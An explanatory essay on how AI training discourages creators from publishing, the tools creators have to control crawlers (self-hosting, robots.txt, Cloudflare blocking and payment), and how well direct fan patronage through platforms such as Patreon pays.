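If AI training discouraged people from making or publishing new work, AI companies would eventually suffer too, which would give them a selfish reason to pay.

In the summer of 2020 Unsplash, a site where photographers give pictures away for anyone to use, released 25,000 of them as a dataset for training commercial AI. Christian Peukert and colleagues compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with photographers whose pictures weren't. The two groups had behaved alike before the release. Afterward, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, the photographers in the dataset uploaded about 40% fewer new pictures than the others, and more of them left the site. The gap widened after Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs.

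The effect on the whole collection was smaller. Peukert and colleagues estimate that over three years the release reduced the variety of new pictures by about 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%.

In a second case, DeviantArt, a site where artists show and sell their work, launched its own image generator in November 2022, and many artists understood that it would train on their work by default. In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2025) compared digital artists with people who make jewellery, dolls and other crafts, using a sample of about 4,900 artists who didn't use AI. The digital artists' postings fell by 21% relative to the craft makers', or by 14% when Lin limited the influence of a few very heavy posters. Successful artists held back about as much as others.

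People in both studies seem to have withheld work from a particular site, with little sign that they stopped working. Lin found no clear fall in Instagram posts by the artists who also posted there, and Peukert and colleagues found no significant change on Instagram either. The artists' pictures on DeviantArt drew about as many views as before, and Lin suggests that anger or fear of future competition explains the fall in posting there better than lost attention does.

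Neither study tests whether payment would bring people back. The best hint is that photographers in the Unsplash dataset were three times more likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars AI training on its pictures. But joining gave them both money and a ban on training, so it is unclear which they wanted. Nobody asked the photographers why they left. They had been giving their pictures away, so at least some of them probably cared more about consent than income and wouldn't change their minds for a small payment.

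AI could in theory improve what people contribute. In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (2024), Gans models sites where people contribute for reasons other than money. The AI learns to produce contributions like theirs, which gives people more reason to make ones that take more effort. This may well describe volunteers answering questions on a forum, but it is less convincing for someone who needs the income from easy jobs to afford to do hard ones.

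Payment might also encourage more new work if it went to creators who fill gaps in what the site offers. Chaimanowong proposes returning some revenue to creators, based on a model in which they can make something by hand at a cost or generate it for free with little control over the result. Without intervention in this model, AI material piles up in some subjects while others are undersupplied, and the audience gradually leaves. The site therefore gains from these payments too.

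Nearly the opposite happens in Luo and colleagues' model, mainly because the payments reward different things. Chaimanowong's site pays for what people post now and needs their work to keep its audience. Luo and colleagues' site pays to use creators' work as training data and makes more money when buyers choose the AI. Luo and colleagues also hold the quality of each creator's work fixed, and they say it is an open question whether payment for data would keep new work coming. To encourage its illustrators to keep drawing, a picture site could tie part of its AI payments to newly accepted pictures, if it could screen out AI-generated ones.

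## What does a creator gain by self-hosting?

Self-hosting gives a creator more say in how her work is treated. She publishes on a website she controls, decides which crawlers to let in, and uses the big platforms mainly to bring people to it. When DeviantArt launched its image generator, artists who disliked it could post less or leave, but they had no say in how the site treated their work.

### The parts of a self-hosted site

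A creator first needs a domain, which is the site's address, such as janedoe.com. It usually costs $10 to $20 a year. To host the pages, she can rent space on a server and run free software such as WordPress, or pay a website builder such as Squarespace to handle the technical work. Either option typically costs $5 to $30 a month.

A creator who self-hosts needs a way to tell people about new work. Most use a mailing list. Some also offer a feed, a file that lists each new post and that readers' apps check automatically. Many post copies or previews on social platforms with a link back to their site. Supporters of independent websites call this POSSE, for "publish on your own site, syndicate elsewhere".

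Few artists run their own servers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,182 artists' personal sites, found through two American artists' associations. Most of the artists used one of eight hosting services, most commonly Squarespace and ArtStation. Of the eight, only the paid version of Wix let artists edit their robots.txt file, the main way to ask crawlers to stay away. Squarespace offered a button that used the file to ask ten AI crawlers to stay away.

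A creator who rents a site must also accept the host's terms. When Liu and colleagues read them, Adobe and ArtStation promised not to train generative AI on customers' work, while Wix reserved the right to train its own AI tools on customers' content to maintain and improve its services. Hosts change their terms, so a creator should check them before choosing a host.

### What platforms can do with uploads

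A creator who posts on a big platform normally keeps her copyright but gives the platform a broad licence. Meta trains its AI models on pictures and captions that adults post publicly on Instagram. Europeans can file an objection but Americans can't, so an illustrator in Ohio who wants to keep her work out of training has to make her account private, which hides it from the clients she wants to reach.

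Reddit's terms let it license users' posts for AI training, and it signed deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024. The press reported that the Google deal was worth about $60 million a year. Reddit doesn't share the licensing revenue with the users who wrote the posts.

These licences also weaken a creator's legal position. If an AI company copies pictures from her own site, she can at least argue that it needed her permission. If she posted them on a Meta platform, Meta can answer that she gave permission when she signed up.

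### Licence notices and signals

The weakest control on a creator's own site is a licence notice, such as "No AI training" at the foot of each page. It makes her wishes clear and may be useful evidence later, but it doesn't stop a crawler. If training is fair use in the United States, a company doesn't need her permission. European law lets her refuse, but a ban in ordinary English may not count, as the photographer Robert Kneschke found when he sued LAION. Creative Commons licences have the same limit, because a "non-commercial" condition applies only to uses that would otherwise need permission.

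In June 2025 Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind those licences, proposed a set of signals for AI. A site owner could ask AI developers for credit, and could also ask them to support her, contribute to the wider pool of shared work, or keep their models open. None of the signals lets her simply refuse, which disappointed many artists. They also depend on AI companies choosing to follow them.

Content signals are a separate scheme with a similar name, run by the network company Cloudflare. Site owners add lines to robots.txt that allow or refuse three uses: search, AI answers and AI training. In July 2026 Cloudflare began testing a fourth signal for how much of a page a bot may keep and reshare. The strictest level allows none of this, the middle one allows excerpts with a link back, and the most permissive allows summaries and full reproduction. When Cloudflare (2025) launched the scheme,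 more than 3.8 million domains were already using its service for telling crawlers not to train on them. Cloudflare says that such preferences can have legal significance, but they don't block bots.

### robots.txt

A robots.txt file is a short text file at the top level of a website. Site owners have used it since 1994, and it became a formal standard in 2022 (Calvano, 2025, *AI Bots and Robots.txt*). Two lines are enough to refuse one crawler. The first names the crawler, and the second, "Disallow: /", covers the whole site.

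A site owner has to know which names to list. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather training material, OAI-SearchBot to index pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User to open a page when somebody asks about it. An illustrator can refuse GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. Google and Apple each use a single crawler for both search and training, so each has defined an extra name, Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended, that no real crawler uses. A site that lists the extra name refuses training and stays in the search engine.

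A robots.txt file matters more in Europe than in the United States. In the EU, it can serve as the machine-readable refusal that takes a work out of the copyright exception that allows commercial data mining. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI models also promise to follow it. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in a suit by the publisher Ziff Davis that ignoring the file doesn't amount to breaking a technical lock.

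More sites are refusing AI crawlers. On 30 November 2026, 21.5% of about 4,500 robots.txt files disallowed GPTBot, up from 12.8% eight weeks earlier, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026). Individual artists lag behind. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, recruited through artists' own networks, and found that over 97% wanted a way to keep crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. In a separate sample, only 49 of the 293 artists who used Squarespace had turned on its setting to refuse AI crawlers.

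### Do AI crawlers obey it?

Many of the artists doubted that AI companies would comply. One asked why "a polite notice on a website" would stop them if copyright didn't. Liu and colleagues set up two websites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers, then monitored them for six months, until March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted by the researchers. Seven obeyed the file, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but crawled anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it, although it obeyed when the researchers asked ChatGPT to open a page.

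Smaller companies did much worse. Liu and colleagues also tested 23 crawlers that outside developers had connected to ChatGPT, and 20 never checked robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, found that bots comply less as the rules get stricter, and that some visit under false names.

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, is the source of the most quoted recent figure. About 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified in Europe reached pages that sites had asked them to avoid, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had listed them by name. TollBit charges AI companies for access to publishers' sites, so it gains when publishers lose faith in robots.txt.

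That figure covers pages fetched to answer users' questions, not for training. TollBit counts every request for a page that robots.txt forbids as a violation, whatever the AI company's stated policy. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a person asked for the page, and Perplexity, an AI search company, takes the same view of its own fetcher. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file. So part of the 15% reflects a disagreement about whether a program that opens a page for someone is a crawler or more like a web browser. A news site that loses a reader each time has good reason to object, but an illustrator may not mind if an art director asks ChatGPT to look through her portfolio.

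The 15% also can't show whether compliance is improving, because it seems to be a share of the fetchers, while TollBit's earlier reports measured the share of visits. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.3% of AI bot visits ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, and TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that this had risen to about 30% by late 2025. The 15% also leaves out bots that TollBit couldn't identify, which are probably the worst behaved.

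TollBit's customers may not be typical either. According to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*, the sample was 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. TollBit found that AI bots scrape European sites far more than North American ones. Data from Cloudflare and from DataDome, another company that sells bot blocking, don't show the same gap, and none of the three companies is measuring illustrators' portfolios.

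### Blocking crawlers

A site owner can block AI crawlers as well as ask them, through robots.txt, to stay away. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, so it receives each page request first, identifies the sender, and can refuse to pass the request on. More than 20% of web domains use the network, and its free plan includes the AI controls. Cloudflare sells security services, so it too has an interest in persuading people that robots.txt isn't enough.

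Blocking Googlebot, Google's crawler, keeps a site's pages out of Google's training data but also out of its search results, which made it difficult for site owners to refuse training. In July 2026 Cloudflare planned to extend its training block to Googlebot. It dropped the plan, and since 15 September site owners have had four settings for training, described in Rijo (2026), *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*.

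| Setting | Training crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon | Search crawlers from Google, Apple and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Let in | Let in |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Let in, with a request in robots.txt not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked everywhere | Blocked everywhere, so the site loses its place in search |

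About 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse AI training, and under 1% refuse search. For most creators, it makes sense to refuse training but allow search. This still relies on a promise, because Google's crawler collects the page and Google then decides how to use it. Google and Apple already honour the request, and Microsoft aims to support it in Bing in early 2027, according to Southern (2026) in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*.

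An illustrator may have to turn on Cloudflare's protection against AI crawlers herself. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* that the automatic protection is for sites that run advertising. Most portfolios carry no ads. She also needs her own domain, because only ArtStation can put a service like this in front of a page at an ArtStation address.

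Network blocking works well against crawlers that identify themselves accurately, even those that ignore robots.txt, such as Bytespider. It works less well against crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers. Some companies collect pages to sell to others. TollBit (2026) catalogued their tools and found that many don't follow robots.txt by default. An AI company that buys pages from one of these suppliers doesn't have to visit the site itself.

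### Charging crawlers

A site can also answer a crawler with a price. Cloudflare's *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* describes how this works:

1. The crawler requests a page.
2. The server replies with code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price, the form of payment and where to send it.
3. The crawler pays and asks again, attaching proof of payment.
4. An intermediary checks the payment, and the server sends the page.

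Charging crawlers protects work about as well as blocking them, since a crawler that won't pay gets nothing. It is unlikely to earn one person much, because fees can be as low as a tenth of a cent a page. Arvid Tchivzhel, a consultant to publishers, told Digiday that preventing and monetising scraping is "very difficult for the average local publisher", and a local newspaper has many more pages to sell than an illustrator.

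Cloudflare is now moving from charging each time a crawler fetches a page to paying sites when their content shapes an AI answer. Its first partners are two AI search firms, Ceramic.ai and You.com, according to The Next Web (2026). That could suit a food writer whose recipes answer people's questions, but a painter may benefit less because paintings rarely do.

### Logins and paywalls

A creator's strongest control is to show the work only to people who have signed in or paid. An ordinary crawler has no account, so it reaches only the login page. Work behind a login also has firmer legal protection, because the European copyright exception for text and data mining requires lawful access, and American law forbids breaking through technical locks on copyrighted work.

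A subscriber can still save pictures from behind a paywall and post them elsewhere, and some scrapers get through badly built paywalls. TollBit sells publishers a test for whether scrapers can get through. The bigger drawback is that a login keeps out art directors and new fans along with the crawlers.

Many artists compromise by showing small versions in public, as some in Liu and colleagues' survey had done. This helps against people who want to print the pictures, but hardly at all against training. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on pictures 512 pixels wide, so a sample big enough to impress a client is big enough to train on. It makes more sense to restrict access to things that no client needs to see, such as layered working files, tutorials and unfinished chapters.

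### Does refusing AI crawlers cost readers?

Refusing crawlers might make a site harder to find. The best evidence is about newspapers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large newspaper sites, 24 of which eventually refused at least one AI crawler in robots.txt. They compared the change in each site's traffic after it refused with the change over the same weeks at sites that hadn't refused, or hadn't yet. The researchers are at Rutgers and Wharton, neither of which sells crawler tools.

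Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of the refusal. The missing bots alone could have explained that, so Zhao and Berman also checked a research company's browsing records for a panel of American households. Visits from those households fell by about as much, but the panel is small and the result could be chance. Even in the main data, the plausible range for the fall was from under 1% to about 13%. When they followed the sites for longer, the estimate stayed negative but stopped being statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

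This probably doesn't apply to a single artist. The typical newspaper in the study had about 3.6 million visits a day. Zhao and Berman repeated the analysis on the 500 largest news sites and found the loss concentrated in the top 50. For sites ranked 101 to 500, the estimate was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero, though traffic data for small sites are less reliable. They think the loss occurred because chatbots mentioned the refusing newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of going to them directly. An illustrator whom ChatGPT has never mentioned can't lose much that way.

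However, there are two reasons not to dismiss the finding. The data stop in May 2024, before Google put AI answers at the top of its search results, and more clients may now ask an assistant to suggest an illustrator. Zhao and Berman also counted a site as refusing if it blocked any AI crawler, so they can't tell whether blocking only training crawlers harms a site. A creator can reduce the risk by blocking training crawlers and allowing search crawlers. Some sites that block both may still be mentioned, since PPC Land (2026) cites an analysis in which blocking didn't reliably remove sites from AI citations.

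### Upkeep, traffic and copies elsewhere

Running a site takes time. Somebody has to install security updates, make backups, and add new crawlers to the blocklist as they appear. A website builder does most of this for a fee, but an artist who runs her own server has to do it herself. If she neglects the security updates, somebody may break in.

Crawlers also raise the cost of servers and of delivering pages, according to Akamai, which sells protection against them. DataDome found that some publishers got about one AI visit for every ten human ones. A photographer on a flat monthly plan won't notice that, but one who pays by the amount of data sent, and whose pages are full of large pictures, might. Liu and colleagues mention reports of AI crawlers sending small websites so much traffic that it resembled an attack.

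The biggest drawback of self-hosting is usually that fewer people find the work. Instagram shows an illustrator's pictures to strangers who like similar things, which her own website doesn't do. In *Your site, your rules*, written for Cloudflare, Lee and Becker say that a small site also has the problem that "nobody can find you in the first place". Creators post copies elsewhere for this reason, but a picture posted to Instagram comes under Meta's terms, even if the original is protected by every tool Cloudflare sells. The illustrator can instead post a cropped detail with a link to her site, though fewer people will probably see it because some platforms favour posts that keep users on the platform.

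Other people also post copies of an artist's work. A fan pins a drawing on Pinterest, a publisher puts the cover on its own website, and a reviewer includes three pages of a comic. The artist's robots.txt file covers only her own site, so a crawler that follows it can still collect her work from the others. Hollie Mengert, for example, couldn't have taken down the pictures that Disney owned.

### What it can't undo

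Moving to a new site doesn't delete copies that companies already hold or undo what trained models have already learned. Common Crawl, for example, keeps its old collections of web pages, so a page it saved in 2019 stays there even if its crawler now follows the site's rules.

Image datasets are a partial exception. LAION's collection contains links and captions rather than pictures, so each new developer has to download the pictures from the linked sites. If a photographer has removed or moved hers, the old links fail. Spawning, a company that builds opt-out tools for artists, designed a file called ai.txt that developers' software is meant to read when it downloads a picture, so a refusal written today could cover a dataset assembled years ago. This works only if the software checks the file, and developers who downloaded the pictures earlier still have them.

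Self-hosting can't prevent imitation. Anyone can save an illustrator's pictures from her site in a browser, and crawler controls don't stop this because no crawler is involved.

### What the creator keeps

The stronger argument for self-hosting is control. Kneschke had to rely on a picture agency's wording, but on his own site he could have written a machine-readable ban. A creator who runs her own site can refuse training, allow search, sell a licence or change her mind later without needing a company's permission.

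A creator who self-hosts also avoids surprise changes to a platform's terms. In 2025 musicians noticed that SoundCloud, a popular site for sharing music, had changed its terms more than a year earlier to allow AI training on their uploads. SoundCloud said it had never used their music to train generative models, and it rewrote the terms after they complained. That happened only because someone read the terms and enough people were angry. Otherwise the musicians would have had to accept the terms or leave behind the followers they had built up there.

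A creator with a mailing list can change services without losing subscribers in this way. She can download their addresses and load them into another service, whereas Instagram doesn't give out its users' email addresses. Her messages may land in a spam folder, but no recommendation system decides who sees them. If her web host raises its prices or adopts terms like Wix's, she can just as easily copy her pages to another host and point her domain at them, and her readers' bookmarks will still work.

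## Can direct payment from fans support creators instead?

A creator with her own site and mailing list still needs people to pay her. Advocates of direct patronage argue that because copies are hard to control, and clones even harder, creators should charge for what nobody can copy. Readers could, for example, pay an author to write her next novel, which nobody can copy until she writes it. Fans could also pay for a commissioned portrait, a place in a small class or a conversation with the author.

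People worked out most of this argument years before generative AI, in response to piracy. Direct payment now brings creators billions of dollars a year, but most of them get very little of it. AI also competes with them in a way that pirates didn't.

### The Street Performer Protocol

The American cryptographers Kelsey and Schneier modeled a payment system for books on street musicians, who play for everyone and carry on as long as enough people put money in the hat. They presented it at a conference in 1998, in *Electronic Commerce and the Street Performer Protocol*, and published a better-known version, *The Street Performer Protocol and Digital Copyrights*, in an online journal in 1999.

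Like the Microsoft engineers who wrote the darknet paper four years later, they expected copyright enforcement to fail. Publishers could hide the buyer's identity in every copy to trace leaks, but that would take a database of everything anyone had ever bought. So they designed a way to pay authors that doesn't depend on stopping copies:

1. The author gives a publisher the opening chapters and a hash of the rest. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a word. It commits the author to a text without revealing it.
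2. They agree on a price for the next chapter and how to split the money. The publisher posts the opening chapters for free, with a running total of donations.
3. Each reader who donates gets a signed promise of a refund, perhaps with interest, if the chapter doesn't appear by a deadline.
4. The publisher, or a separate banker working for a flat fee, holds the donations in the meantime.
5. When the donations reach the price, the publisher releases the chapter into the public domain, where anyone may read and copy it, and the author gets paid. If the deadline passes first, the donors reclaim their money.

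An author might announce that she will release her next novel once readers have contributed $100,000. She doesn't need to care who pays or how many people later read it for free.

Anyone can use the hash to check that the publisher released the promised text, but not to judge whether the text is any good. Kelsey and Schneier relied on reputation for that, and suggested that unknown authors might give away their first few books. They called the protocol "obviously not a complete solution" and thought advertising was among the most promising alternatives.

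The novelist Lawrence Watt-Evans used a simple version in 2004, posting another chapter each time his readers had collectively paid $100. At that price a 30-chapter novel brings in $3,000, and he also had advances from a conventional publisher. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which opened in 2009, made the refundable target familiar, but its backers usually pay for a product of their own, not to make something free for everybody.

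### 1,000 true fans

*1,000 True Fans*, a 2008 essay by *Wired*'s founding executive editor, Kevin Kelly, on his blog, The Technium, gives the best-known estimate of how many fans a creator needs to make a living from direct payment. A true fan buys everything the creator makes, including the hardback, paperback and audiobook versions. If 1,000 true fans each bring in $100 of profit a year, and no label or publisher takes a cut, the creator earns $100,000. Kelly thought $100 was roughly a day's wages, so each fan would contribute about one day's pay a year.

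A creator who makes $50 from each fan needs 2,000 fans to make $100,000, and a duo needs twice as many as a soloist. Occasional buyers might add another 50% to the income. Kelly admitted that his formula could be off by a factor of ten, and that looking after fans can become another full-time job, which many artists don't want and shouldn't take on.

Inflation has changed the sums, since $100 in 2008 was worth about $150 in today's money. The essay is also too optimistic about how quickly fans add up. Kelly reasoned that one new fan a day makes 1,000 in about three years, but some fans leave. If 3% of them stop paying each month, a creator who gains 30 a month will have about 670 after three years. She will never get past 1,000, because with that many fans she would lose 30 a month. If 6% leave each month, her total levels off at 500.

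### Patronage as an answer to AI art

The writer Glyn Moody applied the idea to image generators in 2023, in Techdirt's *In A World Where AI Art Is Cheap And Easy To Generate*. Moody argues that tougher copyright law won't stop copying online and will harm free expression, and that artists should return to the older arrangement of patrons paying them directly. His example is Anne Rea, an artist who gets to know the people who commission her, takes payment in advance and relies on them to buy again and introduce her to their friends. Moody thinks AI can't match this until it has empathy and can form social relationships.

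Moody expects AI to replace many kinds of digital picture, particularly in business, where cost matters more than looks, and to imitate any artist's style without directly copying any element. He also concedes that copyright matters little to people who sell physical objects. So his advice suits a painter with wealthy clients much better than someone who draws book covers on a tablet. His confidence about relationships is now less convincing, because many people talk to AI companions every day.

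### An example with 20,000 followers

Most creators who try direct patronage today sell memberships for a few dollars a month. For example, if 2% of an illustrator's 20,000 social media followers each pay her $5 a month, her 400 patrons bring in $2,000 a month before fees.

A platform that takes 10% keeps 50 cents of a $5 pledge. Card processing typically costs 2.9% plus 30 cents, or about 45 cents, so the creator receives roughly $4.05. The fixed 30 cents takes a larger share of smaller pledges. The table shows how the creator's income depends on the share of followers who pay.

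| Followers who pay | Patrons | Monthly income before fees | Yearly income after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | $500 | $4,900 |
| 1% | 200 | $1,000 | $9,700 |
| 2% | 400 | $2,000 | $19,500 |
| 5% | 1,000 | $5,000 | $48,700 |

A patron who pays $60 a year gives a creator about $49 after fees, nearly the same as the $50 that each of 10 million creators would get from a 1% levy on OpenAI. A creator would need about 310 such patrons to replace $15,000 a year in lost commissions.

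The price in this example is realistic. Patreon, the largest membership platform, had more than 25 million paid memberships in August 2025 and was paying creators more than $2 billion a year, according to Axios' *Patreon crosses $10 billion creator payment milestone* (2025). That is about $80 a year per membership, or a little under $7 a month.

The 2% is much less certain, because platforms rarely publish the share of a creator's followers who pay. Patreon said that more than 700,000 people a month were moving from free to paid memberships, out of more than 100 million free memberships, or about 0.7% a month. Substack, which hosts paid newsletters, has long suggested that 5% to 10% of a writer's free subscribers might pay. But people who have joined a creator's page or signed up for a newsletter are already keener than people who only follow the creator on Instagram, so a creator with 20,000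 social media followers and no mailing list should probably plan for less than 2%.

### What the platforms charge and pay out

Fans can pay creators through services such as Patreon, which typically takes 10%, according to Tubefilter (2026), and Substack, which takes a flat 10%, according to the market research firm Sacra. Bandcamp, where musicians sell recordings and merchandise, takes 15% of digital sales and 10% of physical ones, and artists receive 82% on average, according to Music In Africa's *Bandcamp Fridays pay out $154m*. Ghost is free software for newsletters and memberships. Creators can host it themselves or pay its makers a flat fee that rises with the size of the mailing list.

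| Service | What fans pay for | Service's share, usually before card fees | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patreon | Monthly memberships | Usually 10% | Over $10 billion since 2013 |
| Substack | Newsletters | 10% | Over 5 million paid subscriptions in 2025 |
| Bandcamp | Music and merchandise | 15% digital, 10% physical | $1.85 billion since launch |
| Kickstarter | One-off projects | 5% | $2.5 billion by about 2016 |
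| Ghost | Newsletters and memberships | None, but a flat fee for hosting | Not comparable |

The Kickstarter total comes from a revised version of Kelly's essay, so it is well out of date. It covered just over 100,000 projects, and successful ones averaged 241 backers. That makes about $25,000 a project and $100 a backer, which matches Kelly's figure for a true fan. But most creators can't run a campaign every month, and more than half of Kickstarter projects miss their target and get nothing.

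Fans paid artists and labels $227 million through Bandcamp in 2026, according to Ghost Cult Magazine's *Today is The Final Bandcamp Friday of 2026* (2026). Bandcamp gives up its own share on eight Fridays in the year, and the first of these in 2026 raised $3.6 million, according to V13's *First Bandcamp Friday of 2026 Raises $3.6 Million for Independent Artists* (2026). This money matters a lot to small bands, but $227 million is less than 1% of what the recorded music industry earned worldwide in 2025.

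### How unequal the earnings are

More than 300,000 creators earn money on Patreon, according to Hypebot's *Patreon’s Direct-to-Fan Business Is Growing. Its Workforce Is Shrinking* (2026). Split evenly, Patreon's $2 billion a year comes to about $6,700 each. If the money went only to people earning at least $24,000 a year, as the illustrator with 400 patrons does before fees, it could support at most about 83,000 of them.

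Podcasters earn more on Patreon than most other creators. They made $629 million there in 2025, 33% more than the year before, and more than 47,000 of them now have income from the site, according to Podcasting Today's *Patreon podcast earnings pass $629m as creator growth rises* (2026). That is an average of about $13,400 each, compared with roughly $5,400 for other creators on the site.

A typical creator earns far less than these averages, because a few very successful ones pull them up. The best detail comes from outsiders who collect data from Patreon's public pages. *Life in Patreonia* (Hecker, 2023) used such estimates for December 2022 to sort projects into four groups by income. In the lowest group, which held 100,000 projects, the median project had 5 patrons and made about $28 a month. The average across all creators with paying members is far higher, at about 87 paid memberships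 each, based on Patreon's total of 25 million and the marketing site Backlinko's figure of around 286,000 such creators.

*"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025) analyzes Patreon earnings more formally and finds that the top earnings follow a pattern closer to investment income than to wages, and that creators who already have a lot tend to gain the most. The paper attributes this to other platforms. Patreon has had few ways to help strangers find creators, so their earnings there mostly reflect how much attention they get from Instagram, YouTube or Twitch. Where earnings were more concentrated, both the average and the typical creator earned less. Patreon is only one source of income, though, so the figures can't show how unequal creators' total earnings are.

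A broader 2026 survey of 5,095 creators had a similar result, with 67% earning less than $10,000 a year from their content (TheWrap, *A 67% Majority of Creators Earn Less Than $10,000 per Year*, 2026). Those earnings include advertising and brand deals as well as patronage. Content wasn't the main source of income for 62% of those surveyed.

Patronage probably won't replace a salary for most creators who turn to it after losing commissions to AI. A small income can still be enough for hobbyists who are happy to cover the cost of their materials.

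### David Revoy gives his comic away

The French illustrator David Revoy works much as Kelsey and Schneier imagined. Since 2014 he has drawn *Pepper&Carrot*, a web comic that he publishes free and without advertising. Its Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy, change and sell it as long as they credit him. He also posts the layered files he works from. Volunteers have translated the comic into dozens of languages, and the French publisher Glénat printed it as a series of books. Glénat owed him no royalty but became one of his patrons.

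Readers pay Revoy on Patreon and several smaller services. For much of the comic's life, his Patreon supporters paid each time he finished an episode, so they were paying for new work and not for access. They paid after release, whereas the Street Performer Protocol collects money beforehand, but neither method requires stopping people from copying finished work. Revoy had advantages when he started, since he had already worked on well-known open-source films and was popular with free software users.

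Revoy still objects to AI training. He writes in *My brushstrokes against AI-art* that thousands of his pictures from the past 20 years were included "without my consent" in LAION-5B, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. He jokes that everything image generators make is derived from his work, if only by 0.00001%.

He has reason to object even though he lets anyone copy his comic, because his licence requires credit and image generators don't provide it. The licence may not help him legally if training needs no permission. Many people who share their work with readers also don't want to help build a machine that competes with them.

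Revoy has responded to AI by changing how he paints. He now leaves more of his brushstrokes visible because he thinks they carry his identity, though he expects AI to learn to imitate them eventually. He admits, with some discomfort, that pressure from AI has given him a stronger personal style. When a reader asked about a model that would draw like him, Revoy replied that people could already ask Stable Diffusion for his style, although it worked better for more famous artists. He was sure that somebody would train a special model on his work if it ever became valuable enough.

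Revoy's income doesn't depend on winning this argument, because his patrons want the next episode of his story, not just pictures in his style. But he can't withdraw the comic from training without giving up the free release that his arrangement depends on. Anyone who uses the Street Performer Protocol has the same problem, since releasing a novel into the public domain also lets AI companies use it for free and with no legal risk.

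### Free riding

When everybody gets the work whether or not they paid, each reader is tempted to let the others pay. Economists call this free riding.

Refundable pledges remove part of the temptation not to give. Suppose 4,000 readers each value an author's next book at $20, and the author asks for $20,000. If they all give $5, each gains $15. A reader who makes an ordinary donation could lose her $5 if the others don't give enough, but a refundable pledge is returned if the campaign fails. If it succeeds, she gets a book she values at $20 for $5.

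She might still hope that the other 3,999 readers will cover the cost, and they nearly always can without her. Her $5 changes the outcome only if the total would otherwise fall just short of the target. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok suggested a further improvement, paying pledgers a bonus if the campaign fails, so that they gain whether or not it succeeds. Kelsey and Schneier's refund "with interest" is a mild form of this bonus.

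Kelsey and Schneier proposed releasing a novel in instalments, each with its own smaller fundraising goal, because they thought readers would give more readily if they could see an immediate effect. They also expected some donors to give for the pleasure of being a patron of the arts, or for extras such as a raffle for lunch with the author.

Many creators avoid the problem by keeping their finished work public, where clients and new fans can see it, and selling access to early chapters, working files or a members' chat room.

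### Depending on a few companies

Kelly wanted creators to deal with fans directly, but in practice a company usually stands between them. 404 Media's *Patreon Lays Off 20 Percent of Its Workforce* reports that Patreon laid off 93 people, a fifth of its staff, in July 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Conte, called the business "healthy and strong", and Hypebot notes that fans were paying more than ever. Bandcamp has been sold twice since 2022, and Houghton (2026), in *New Bandcamp Layoffs*, reports that it laid off more engineers in mid-2026, which alarmed some artists into looking for alternatives.

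Neither site has stopped paying creators, but a creator who relies on one company for her rent has reason to worry when it cuts its staff or changes its prices. In 2017 Patreon announced a new charge on every pledge, which would have been especially expensive for people who gave $1 to each of several artists. It dropped the plan after patrons began cancelling. Apple also takes up to 30% of what fans pay for memberships through its payment system in Patreon's iPhone app.

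A creator who moves to another platform can lose patrons, because she can't always take their payment arrangements with her and those who have to enter their card details again may not bother. Substack makes moving easier because payments go through the writer's own account, so she can take paying subscribers to Ghost or another service.

The companies are also trying to become places where fans find new creators. Patreon has built a feed that recommends creators, according to Axios' *Patreon expands access to discovery network to grow creators' paid audiences* (2026), and says its discovery tools, including the feed, bring creators more than a million new members a month. Most of these are probably free members, since Patreon had more than 165 million free memberships by then. Finding fans through Patreon would make creators less dependent on Instagram and YouTube, but it would also give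 Patreon more influence over who gets paid.

AI companies want this business too. In September 2026 OpenAI hired Sam Yam, who founded Patreon with Conte, and two of his former deputies to run a new division for creators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings in Patreon's Founders to Build a Creator Business* (2026). Conte stayed at Patreon, despite the plural "Founders" in the headline. Some creators may end up collecting fans' payments through a company they accuse of using their work without permission.

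### People without fans

Direct patronage suits people whose names the audience knows, but a great deal of creative work is anonymous. Hardly anyone could name the session guitarist on a song they love, the illustrator who drew a textbook's diagrams or the voice actor who recorded a phone menu. Their customers are companies, which want a job done and won't pay for a fan membership.

AI also threatens these creators most directly. The cartoonist behind Finding Dee's *Swimming Parallel to the AI Riptide* works as a graphic designer by day and is already losing jobs to cheap AI flyers and logos. He advises other cartoonists to tell stories so personal that AI has no similar ones to learn from. That's sensible advice for a cartoonist, but it won't bring back his lost design work, which paid for the comic before AI. Patrons can replace some of that income, but only once the comic has readers.

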